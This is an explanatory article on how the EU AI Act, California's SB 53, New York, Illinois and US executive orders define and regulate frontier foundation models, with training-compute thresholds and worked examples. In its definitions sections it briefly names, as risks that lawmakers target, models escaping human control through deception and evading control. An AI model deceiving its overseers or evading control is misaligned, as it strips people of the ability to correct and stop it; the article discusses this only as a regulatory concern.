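# Regulating frontier foundation models: what they are, who builds them and why regulators focus on them

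## What is a foundation model, and what makes one a frontier model?

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained on a broad range of data that people can adapt to many tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are foundation models, and so are many of the models that generate images, speech or computer code. The most capable foundation models are called frontier models. A handful of companies build them, mostly using computing power owned by a few large cloud providers, and since 2023 governments in Europe and the United States have written rules aimed specifically at those companies. What these rules cover depends on the definitions of "foundation model" and "frontier model", and researchers and lawmakers have used more than one definition of each.

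### The Stanford definition

Researchers at Stanford University, in a large group that included Bommasani and Hudson, introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They applied it to any model trained on broad data, "generally using self-supervision at scale", that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks, which are the particular jobs a model does after its general training. Their examples were BERT, a language model that Google had built into its search engine; GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator; and CLIP, a model trained on images and text together. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a technical survey, still identifies the same three features: broad data, self-supervision and adaptability.

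Training on broad data lets a model handle many kinds of task, though nobody has found a precise test for breadth. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, suggests calling data broad if they cover many economically or strategically useful tasks. A large collection of web pages counts as broad under this definition, unlike a set of weather records.

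Self-supervision makes it affordable to train on that much material. In ordinary supervised training, people label every example by hand, such as marking a photograph as a cat or a dog, and the cost of labeling limits how much data a developer can use. In self-supervised training, the data itself supplies the answers. BERT learned to predict hidden words in a sentence from the words on either side, and the GPT models learn to predict the next word from the words before it, so nobody has to label the text. Because the definition includes the word "generally", a model trained some other way can still qualify.

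Foundation models are more adaptable than older AI systems, which developers mostly built for one job each. A company can fine-tune a foundation model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task, or just write a prompt, a description of the task in ordinary language. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. Bommasani and colleagues report that at that size the model could take on a new task from a prompt alone, although nobody had trained it to do so or foreseen that it would.

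The group chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and serves as a base on which others build. It rejected "general-purpose model" because that term doesn't convey this, though EU legislators later adopted a nearly identical one. "Foundation" also conveys a risk, since a flaw in the base passes into whatever people build on it. By 2021 almost all leading language systems were adaptations of a few models such as BERT and T5, so the biases of one model could appear in many products.

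### From training run to product

Building a foundation model starts with pretraining. The developer splits a large body of text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model predicts them one after another. When a prediction is poor, the training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces broad abilities, including translation, summarising and writing code.

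A freshly pretrained model can do little reliably except continue text, so developers train it further. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this later training.

When they release a model, some developers keep it on servers they control and let customers use it through a chatbot or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. Others publish the model's parameters, also known as weights, so that anyone can download and run it. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can add safeguards after release, or withdraw the model if testing reveals a serious problem. The developer of an open-weight model cannot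 change or recall copies that others have downloaded, so Anderljung and colleagues argue for withholding the weights of potentially dangerous models until releasing them is demonstrably safe.

The company that trains the model is its developer. A deployer, such as a bank or a hospital, uses the model in a product or service. A cloud provider rents out the computing power used to train and run models; the three largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The roles can overlap, and Google holds all three.

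Statutes define these roles a little differently. Under the EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a model's "provider" is the company that develops it (or has it developed) and markets it under the company's own name, whether for a fee or for free. If a software firm builds a note-taking tool for doctors on someone else's model and a hospital buys the tool, the act treats the firm as a "downstream provider" and the hospital as the "deployer", whereas everyday usage would call both deployers. In California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), to "deploy" a frontier model is to make it available to a third party, so the deployer is usually the developer.

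### Three legal definitions

The EU, California and the US federal government have each put the Stanford idea into legal language. The federal version was the "dual-use foundation model" of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The federal version is still useful for comparison because its drafters made choices that those in the EU and California avoided.

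| Element | EU AI Act: general-purpose AI model | California SB 53: foundation model | Executive Order 14110: dual-use foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Large amounts, as a typical case only | Broad data set | Broad data |
| Self-supervision | Typical case only | Absent | "Generally" present |
| Size | Absent | Absent | At least tens of billions of parameters |
| Breadth | Significant generality; competence at a wide range of distinct tasks | Designed for generality of output; adaptable to a wide range of tasks | Applicable across a wide range of contexts |
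| Use in other products | Suitable for integration into a variety of downstream systems | Absent | Absent |
| Danger | Absent | Absent | High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health |
| Special clauses | Leaves out models still in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market | None | Safeguards do not take a model out of the definition |

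The EU defines a general-purpose model by what it can do. It mentions self-supervised training on large amounts of data only as an example, so a model trained in another way could still be covered. None of the other definitions refers to competence or to integration in other companies' systems, or exempts models still in research and development. "Significant generality" is hard to apply. The European Commission concluded in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that no list of tasks could determine whether a model qualifies. It chose an indicative test that combines the amount of computation used in training with the kind of output (language, or images and video made from text). Evidence of a model's real abilities can override that test in exceptional cases. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the act changed the definition of a safety component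 and added two definitions of company size to the same article, but the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the definition of a general-purpose model unchanged.

California's definition is the shortest of the three. It is unusual in using the word "designed", which refers to the developer's intention, while the EU wording refers to the result. The definition has very little legal effect on its own, but it is the basis for a second one, "frontier model", which adds a test of computing power. A "frontier developer" includes anyone who has begun to train such a model, so the law can apply to a company before the model is finished.

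Only the executive order made danger part of the definition. A model qualified if it performed well, or if someone could easily modify it to perform well, at tasks such as helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or escaping human control through deception. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model. This was sensible, because users have often found ways around safeguards, but it meant officials had the hard job of establishing what a model could do without them. The EU and California leave danger out of the basic definition and deal with it in a second tier.

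### Two meanings of "frontier"

People use the word "frontier", which describes that second tier, in two senses. Toner and Fist, policy analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security, distinguished them after workshops with academics, companies and civil society groups. In one sense, frontier models are those at or beyond the current cutting edge. This frontier moves as the field advances, and it can be "thin", including only models of unprecedented scale or ability, or "thick", also including some that are slightly behind. In the other sense, a frontier model is any model above a certain level of risk, regardless of when it was built.

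In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count general-purpose systems as frontier if their performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art, so the set changes as the best systems improve. Anderljung and colleagues instead define frontier models by the danger they could pose, as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include weapons design by non-experts, offensive hacking and evasion of human control, which are also on the executive order's list, and persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, which is not.

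The definition uses "could" deliberately, because many of the precautions the paper proposes, such as assessing risks before training begins, only make sense before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. A rule that required proof of danger would not apply until the developer had trained the model, and perhaps published its weights. Proof is also hard to get, because no developer can test a model on every task it might perform, and some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew. The paper cites modular arithmetic and answering questions in Persian, though it notes that researchers dispute how sudden such jumps really are. The "could" in this definition therefore covers cases where no one yet knows whether a model is dangerous, which the executive order's narrower phrase "could be easily modified" does not.

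According to the 2023 paper, no deployed model had capabilities this severe at the time, but regulators should assume that the next generation might have them. That assumption looks less speculative now. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service noted that the Trump administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Anderljung and colleagues exclude narrow models from their definition of a frontier model, even dangerous ones such as a model built only to search for more toxic compounds or more virulent pathogens. They reason that the developer of such a model intended the harm or at least foresaw it. Existing law can deal with that developer, or more targeted law could, and liability is much easier to establish when the harm was obvious from the model's purpose. Their definition does include a foundation model that a user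 could fine-tune to be dangerous in the same narrow way. Some models are harder to classify. Toner and Fist mention AlphaFold, the protein-folding model, whose successors might pose serious risks although it resembles neither a chatbot nor a weapons project, and they leave open how to treat it.

A model can be "frontier" in both senses at first and later in only one. The first model able to guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon would be a frontier model in both senses when its developer finished it. Three years later, ten other developers might have models just as good, some of them open-weight, while the leaders were far ahead. The original and its ten equals would no longer be frontier models in the cutting-edge sense, but they would still be in the danger sense because the weapon would be as deadly as before. Anderljung and colleagues add that the threshold for danger can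 also shift. Better defences, say against pandemics or hacking, could take some models out of the category, while more efficient training methods bring the same abilities within reach of developers with less computing power.

The cutting-edge sense leaves out older models that may still be dangerous. The danger sense requires someone to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before anyone can tell whether the rules apply to it, and some of the white paper's authors preferred the cutting-edge sense for that reason. Toner and Fist also prefer it. They worry most about how little anyone knows about where the most advanced general-purpose models are heading, so they want rules that give governments insight into those models first.

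Lawmakers have mostly defined frontier models by comparison with the most advanced models, while also considering the danger they pose. The EU's AI Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. California's legislators said they wanted to track the frontier and spare smaller companies behind it, and they told a state department to recommend every year whether the definition needs updating. In the same findings, which AGORA reproduces, they acknowledged that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The US federal government instead bases its definition almost entirely on danger. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, a classified test of cyber capabilities determines which systems are "covered frontier models".

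The choice of definition matters a good deal for any claim that few companies build frontier models. If the frontier is the leading edge, the claim is close to true by definition, because only a few developers can be there at any one time. Checking the claim requires counting developers if "frontier" instead means models capable of severe harm, and that count will tend to rise as old capabilities become common.

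### Training compute

Whichever sense they prefer, regulators need something to measure, and the usual candidate is training compute: the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of the kind computers perform on decimal numbers. (It is an amount of work. Chipmakers advertise FLOP per second, which is a speed.) For the language models at issue here, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

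training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four more.

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. The largest model in Meta's Llama 3 family has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which by the same formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times as much. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the same figure for its training budget. The EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP, falls between the two.

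Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any given token. For these models, the rule counts only the active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does. The total must also include later training if the law requires it. California's law does, and it includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

The same arithmetic shows how quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated. GPT-3, a leading model in 2020, took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ by the estimate in *UberWeb*. It used more than five times as much compute as GPT-3 despite having less than a twentieth of the parameters, because its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion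 for GPT-3. With 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B would have fallen below the minimum size in Executive Order 14110 regardless of its capabilities.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, because how a developer uses it matters too. DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with almost the same amount, 5.46 × 10²³ and 5.63 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but about four times as much training text, and it was clearly the better model. Training methods also keep improving, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Nor does compute measure the range of tasks a model can do. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not a general-purpose model because it only transcribes speech.

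The link between training compute and capability has weakened further in recent years. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, point to models that improve their answers by computing for longer while they respond to a user, computation that counts of training operations exclude. They also point to training on text generated by other models, and to updates so frequent that it is hard to tell a new model from a revised one. Customers also raise a model's capability after release by giving it tools such as a search engine or by finding better prompts.

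Erben and colleagues nonetheless recommend compute as the best measure available before a model is in use. A developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it rises with cost, so it directs attention to the companies with the most resources. But they would use it only to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models at any given time. Compute becomes a worse measure of any particular level of capability every year, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach that level. It is therefore a poor way to identify frontier models when the term is defined by how dangerous they are.

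## How do laws decide which models and companies to cover?

The EU, California, New York and Illinois all use compute as the first test of whether their laws cover an advanced model, though it may be a poor guide to danger. The EU's rules begin at 10²³ FLOP and become stricter at 10²⁵, whatever the size of the company. The three states' laws begin at 10²⁶ and use revenue to decide which companies have heavier duties.

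### The European Union's two tiers

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model doesn't include a compute threshold, so the European Commission set one in its July 2025 guidelines. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or make images or video from text. The Commission chose 10²³ because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission raised the threshold from an earlier draft after deciding that its smallest example models, which academics and non-profit groups had built for research, did not represent the models the act should cover. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but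 the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Most of the duties at this level, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, concern documentation. A provider must keep technical documentation ready for the EU's AI Office, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of free, open-source models do not have to keep the technical documentation, inform downstream companies or appoint a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk.

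Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, officials presume that a model matches the most advanced ones, and so poses systemic risk, once its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs and reserve the computing power well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pretraining starts. A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission before the model exists. If the estimate is below 10²⁵, the provider must still monitor the computing power it actually uses, because later training can push the total over the threshold.

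The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a provider contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. The provider carries the burden of proof and would typically submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. It cannot rely on safeguards to rebut the presumption, because in the Commission's view the risk remains and must still be managed. The provider's duties continue while the objection is considered and end only if the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument.

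A provider can, however, argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. The act's threshold is fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Commission expects the bar for "most advanced" to rise over time and will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. The provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP probably has a fair case in late 2026, while one whose model used fifty times as much has almost none.

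The Commission may also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the act lists the factors it considers, which include the number of parameters, benchmark results and the number of business users. A provider that disagrees must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

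Whether a model crosses the threshold depends on what counts toward its total training compute. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main pretraining run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a company can't stay under the threshold by presenting each stage of training as a separate model.

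A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Developers often keep the original model's compute secret. When it is unknown and the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier compares its own compute with a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

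### California, New York and Illinois

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later training, and has no presumptions or designations. A frontier developer that releases such a model must publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

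A frontier developer counts as large, and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, responds to the results, secures unreleased weights and manages risks from using its own models internally. In its transparency reports, it must summarise its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

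The law does not cover most companies that adapt someone else's model. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power, which most naturally refers to the person's own use. A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore not become a frontier developer.

New York ended up with nearly the same law after amending its first version. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Under the December text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model qualified as a frontier model if it used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than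 $100 million in compute. A model distilled from a frontier model also qualified if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole article and replaced it with definitions that follow California's almost word for word. This removed the distillation clause, the cost tests and a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact, but with the heavier ones applying to a narrower group of companies.

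The deletion made little difference to outside companies that distil a rival's model. Every duty in the December text fell on a "large developer", which had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A start-up that distilled a leading model for $6 million would have produced a frontier model under that text, but would have had no duties. The clause would mainly have affected companies that were already large developers, by extending their duties to the cheaper models they derive from their own leading models.

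New York kept or added a few requirements that California lacks. Frontier developers must report an incident within 72 hours. Before operating a frontier model in the state, a large frontier developer must file a statement naming its principal owners. It must also renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the supervising office's operating costs.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Greenberg Traurig summarises in *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act has the same 10²⁶ and $500 million tests. Its main addition is a yearly audit, starting in 2028, by an independent auditor with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor has access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the audit report, with redactions,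 within 30 days of receiving it.

| Law and tier | Test | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose AI model | Over 10²³ FLOP and generates language, images or video (indicative only) | Technical documentation, information for downstream companies, copyright policy, summary of training content | August 2, 2025 (August 2, 2027 for models already on the market) |
| EU: systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ FLOP (rebuttable), or designation by the Commission | The duties above, plus notification, model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | As above |
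| California: frontier developer | Over 10²⁶ operations, later training included | Basic transparency report, incident reports within 15 days, no misleading statements on catastrophic risk | January 1, 2026 |
| California: large frontier developer | As above, and revenue over $500 million | The duties above, plus published safety framework, risk assessments, summaries on internal use | January 1, 2026 |
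| New York, December 2025 text: large developer | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute cost, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million; and over $100 million spent in total | Safety protocol, safeguards, incident reports within 72 hours, no deployment at unreasonable risk | Replaced in March 2026 |
| New York, final text | Same two tests as California | As California, but with 72-hour incident reports; large frontier developers also file an ownership statement and share the office's costs | January 1, 2027 |
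| Illinois | Same two tests as California | As New York's final text, but with a yearly ownership statement; large frontier developers also undergo a yearly independent audit | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |

### Three invented developers

These tests classify the same companies differently, as three imaginary examples show. Each company offers chatbots in the EU and in all three states.

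Alder has $2 billion in annual revenue and a model trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same amount as the largest Llama 3 model. In the EU, officials presume that the model poses systemic risk, and Alder must meet the full set of duties unless it persuades the Commission that the model has fallen behind the most advanced ones. Alder has no duties under the state laws. Its revenue is four times their $500 million threshold, but revenue matters only if a company has a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 2.6 times the amount Alder used.

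Birch has only $80 million in revenue, but investors have paid for a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU treats Birch as it treats Alder, though Birch would find it much harder to rebut the presumption because its model is at twenty times the threshold. Under the state laws, Birch is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish the basic report and notify the authorities of incidents, but it needs no safety framework, risk assessment or audit. The civil penalties in the New York and Illinois laws for failing to publish or report apply only to large frontier developers, so those states have little means of enforcing even these light duties against Birch.

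The December version of New York's law would probably have made Birch a large developer, required to write a safety protocol and legally banned from reckless deployment. That version set a threshold of $100 million in compute cost, and the later switch to revenue removed Birch from the category. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in a large training run, assuming 40% of its advertised peak. Birch would need about 139 million hours of chip time, or roughly $280 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Newer chips would reduce the cost, but it would have to fall by almost two-thirds to drop below $100 million.

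Cedar is a small company that trains a model with 40 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, much of it text that Birch's model generated. Training takes 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, on the same assumptions, costs about $6.7 million. No state law applies to Cedar. In the EU, Cedar is at least the provider of a general-purpose model, since its training compute is well above 10²³ FLOP.

Whether Cedar's model also poses systemic risk is a harder question. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that compute used for the original model counts towards the total for a model distilled from it. A company can easily apply this rule when it distils its own model. If the rule also applies to Cedar, which doesn't know how much compute Birch used, Birch's 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP count towards Cedar's total and immediately put its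 model in the upper tier.

If officials instead regard Cedar as having modified Birch's model, the one-third rule applies. A third of Birch's actual total is 6.7 × 10²⁵, far more than Cedar used, but the fallback for companies that can't know the total is 3.3 × 10²⁴, which Cedar exceeds. Oddly, Cedar would therefore have more obligations if it couldn't know Birch's total than if it could. If Cedar's model counts as a new one, trained from scratch on machine-generated text, it stays in the lower tier unless the Commission designates it.

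| Developer | EU | California, New York and Illinois | New York's December 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, $2 billion revenue | Systemic risk, with some chance of rebuttal | Not covered | Not covered |
| Birch: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $80 million revenue | Systemic risk | Frontier developer, light duties | Large developer, full duties |
| Cedar: 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, distilled from Birch's model | General-purpose model; systemic risk unclear | Not covered | Frontier model, but no duties |

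The state laws exempt Alder because of its model and Birch because of its revenue. EU law is harder for both companies to avoid, and may be for Cedar too, but it leaves some uncertainty about a small company's obligations.

### How many models the thresholds cover

Counts of the models above each threshold usually come from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models. When the Commission's guidelines appeared in July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch had identified at least 201 models at the 10²³ level and another 126 that might reach it. Epoch's 2025 data included 33 models above 10²⁵. Raising the threshold a hundredfold therefore excluded about five-sixths of the models identified at the lower level.

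These are counts of models, and several can come from one company. They rely partly on estimates, because many developers don't publish their training compute. They also don't match the legal categories exactly. For example, a database may list a base model and a later version with extra reinforcement learning separately, while the Commission treats them as one model with a single life cycle. Official figures should help, because the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed statements.

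The number of models above any fixed compute threshold will grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶ (both 90% intervals). They projected how much compute developers will devote to training each year, then divided it among training runs of different sizes based on how developers had divided it in the past. They also forecast that each year will bring more new models over the threshold than the year before.

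Those ranges are wide because the method has to assume a lot. If developers put a larger share of their computing power into answering users, or into a few very large training runs, fewer models will pass a given threshold than past patterns suggest. But even the low end is about three times Epoch's 2025 count. Even at the low end, a category that lawmakers designed for the most advanced models would contain a hundred or more, most of them well behind the leaders.

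Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with hardly any growth. That is close to the ten to twenty models that Erben and colleagues thought a compute test should cover. The drawback is that a developer's legal position would depend on what its competitors had done, possibly in secret. A planned training run that was covered in January could fall outside the law by June because a rival had trained a much larger model.

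### The case for a compute trigger

Everyone involved agrees that compute is an imperfect measure. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the fullest explanation for using it anyway in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which shares its title with the later study for the Joint Research Centre. Like Erben and colleagues after them, they valued compute because developers can estimate it early and outsiders can check it. They also pointed out that it costs very little to calculate, whereas testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes skilled people and can't start until the model exists.

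The Commission chose compute for similar reasons. Compute combines the number of parameters and the amount of data into one figure, so a single threshold can replace two, and most companies can estimate it fairly easily. Ease of estimation matters most at 10²³ FLOP, where hundreds of providers must work out whether the act applies to them. A trigger based on test results would also make the early notice that the EU asks for impossible.

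California's legislators drew on the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. It compares thresholds based on the developer (such as its number of employees), cost (including compute), the model (such as its benchmark results) and impact (such as the number of users). The experts considered generic tests of company size undesirable on the whole. They found compute the most attractive cost-based option, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes. They also saw promise in thresholds based on risk evaluations and observed impact, if regulators could solve the practical problems of using them.

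SB 53 follows that advice only partly, because it combines compute with revenue, which is a generic test of company size. Starting by January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated the question is to settle, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three. Revenue is simple enough to determine, but private companies' accounts, unlike those of listed companies, are not public.

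Heim and Koessler saw compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations, rather than compute, should then determine what precautions the developer must take. The EU's upper tier works much like this, because the provider can object to a model's inclusion but must evaluate the model either way. The state laws come close in a different way, by letting large developers set their own risk thresholds and holding them to those thresholds.

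### The case against it

Most objections to compute thresholds start from the fact that they stay fixed while the technology changes. As training methods improve, dangerous abilities may in time appear in models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ or even 10²⁵ operations, so a threshold can become too high to cover them. Meanwhile, cheaper chips bring more and more unremarkable models over the same threshold, so it can also become too low to exclude them.

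One response is to update the number, which is easier in the EU than in the states. Article 51 of the AI Act instructs the Commission to amend the thresholds when technical progress requires it. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act. California's department can only send recommendations to the legislature. The New York office and the Illinois agency can suggest changes in yearly reports, the first due in 2028 and 2029 respectively, but the 10²⁶ figure stays in the statute until legislators vote to change it.

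Another problem is that neither the EU nor the states count the compute a finished model uses while it answers, though they all count reinforcement learning. A developer could let a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP work for hours on every problem, and get much better results, without adding to the total that determines whether the state laws apply.

Laws differ in whether they allow regulators to correct for misclassified models. The Commission can designate a powerful model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations and release a harmless one trained with more. The state laws don't allow either kind of exception. If a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations turned out to give expert help with biological weapons, its developer would have no duties under SB 53, however large the company was. The law only encourages developers to report incidents with such models.

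How much a misclassification matters depends on the duties that follow. Covering a harmless model by mistake places little burden on its developer if the developer only has to send a notice or publish a short report, which is all the states require of a small frontier developer. The burden is much heavier when the duties include continuous risk assessment, as they do in the EU. Missing a dangerous model is a serious error under any of these laws. On balance, the objections seem stronger against 10²⁶ as an absolute boundary than against 10²⁵ as a presumption. They don't show that another single measure would work better, since a capability test can be run only after the model exists.

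### Regulating the company instead

A more radical response is to decide coverage by company rather than by model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in June 2025. Their rules would cover a company based on what it is and does as a whole, using a trigger such as its annual spending on AI research and development. Once a company qualified, its duties would not depend on whether a particular model had crossed a numerical threshold.

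Supporters of company-based rules point partly to the weaknesses of compute as a way to decide which models to cover, especially now that models gain so much from work after pretraining. They also point to risks that arise inside the company. Thieves may steal its model weights or research secrets, and staff may use a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it. How well the company handles these risks depends on its security, internal controls and management, which are the same for every model it builds. Banking and insurance supervisors already examine the whole institution as well as individual loans or policies.

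The state laws already combine a test of the model with a test of the company. SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A test of the company then determines whether it has heavier duties, such as writing a frontier AI framework that covers governance, security and internal use.

Revenue is the weak part of that hybrid because the danger comes from what a company has built, not how much its customers have paid. Birch has one of the most capable models in the world but few customers, which is plausible for a research company in its early years. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so if Birch's revenue jumped from $80 million in 2027 to $3 billion in 2028, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2029. The affiliates clause helps only if another company controls Birch or one owner controls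 both, so a technology giant that had invested billions for a minority stake would normally add nothing to the total.

Revenue indicates whether a company can afford lawyers, auditors and compliance staff, so a revenue test fits the California legislators' wish to spare smaller companies. But a company that can raise $280 million for a single training run can presumably afford to document its safety measures, even if its revenue is low.

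A test based on spending would cover Birch, because it would apply while the company was spending, before any product reached the market. It would also cover a company that kept every model below 10²⁶ operations but trained a dozen of them, or put its effort into reinforcement learning and better tools. As chips get cheaper, a fixed spending threshold would continue to single out companies that invest heavily, whereas more and more companies could reach a fixed compute threshold. Anthropic is among those that have proposed a spending test as an alternative to one based on revenue.

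However, spending is harder to measure than compute. A company that builds both chatbots and warehouse robots would have to decide which engineers' salaries count as AI research. One that trains on its parent's data centres, or pays with credits from an investor, may have no real price to report. The December version of New York's law addressed the pricing problem by valuing compute at average published US cloud prices at the start of training, whatever the developer had paid. But it counted only the final training run, leaving out experiments, failed runs and staff, which can cost more than the run itself.

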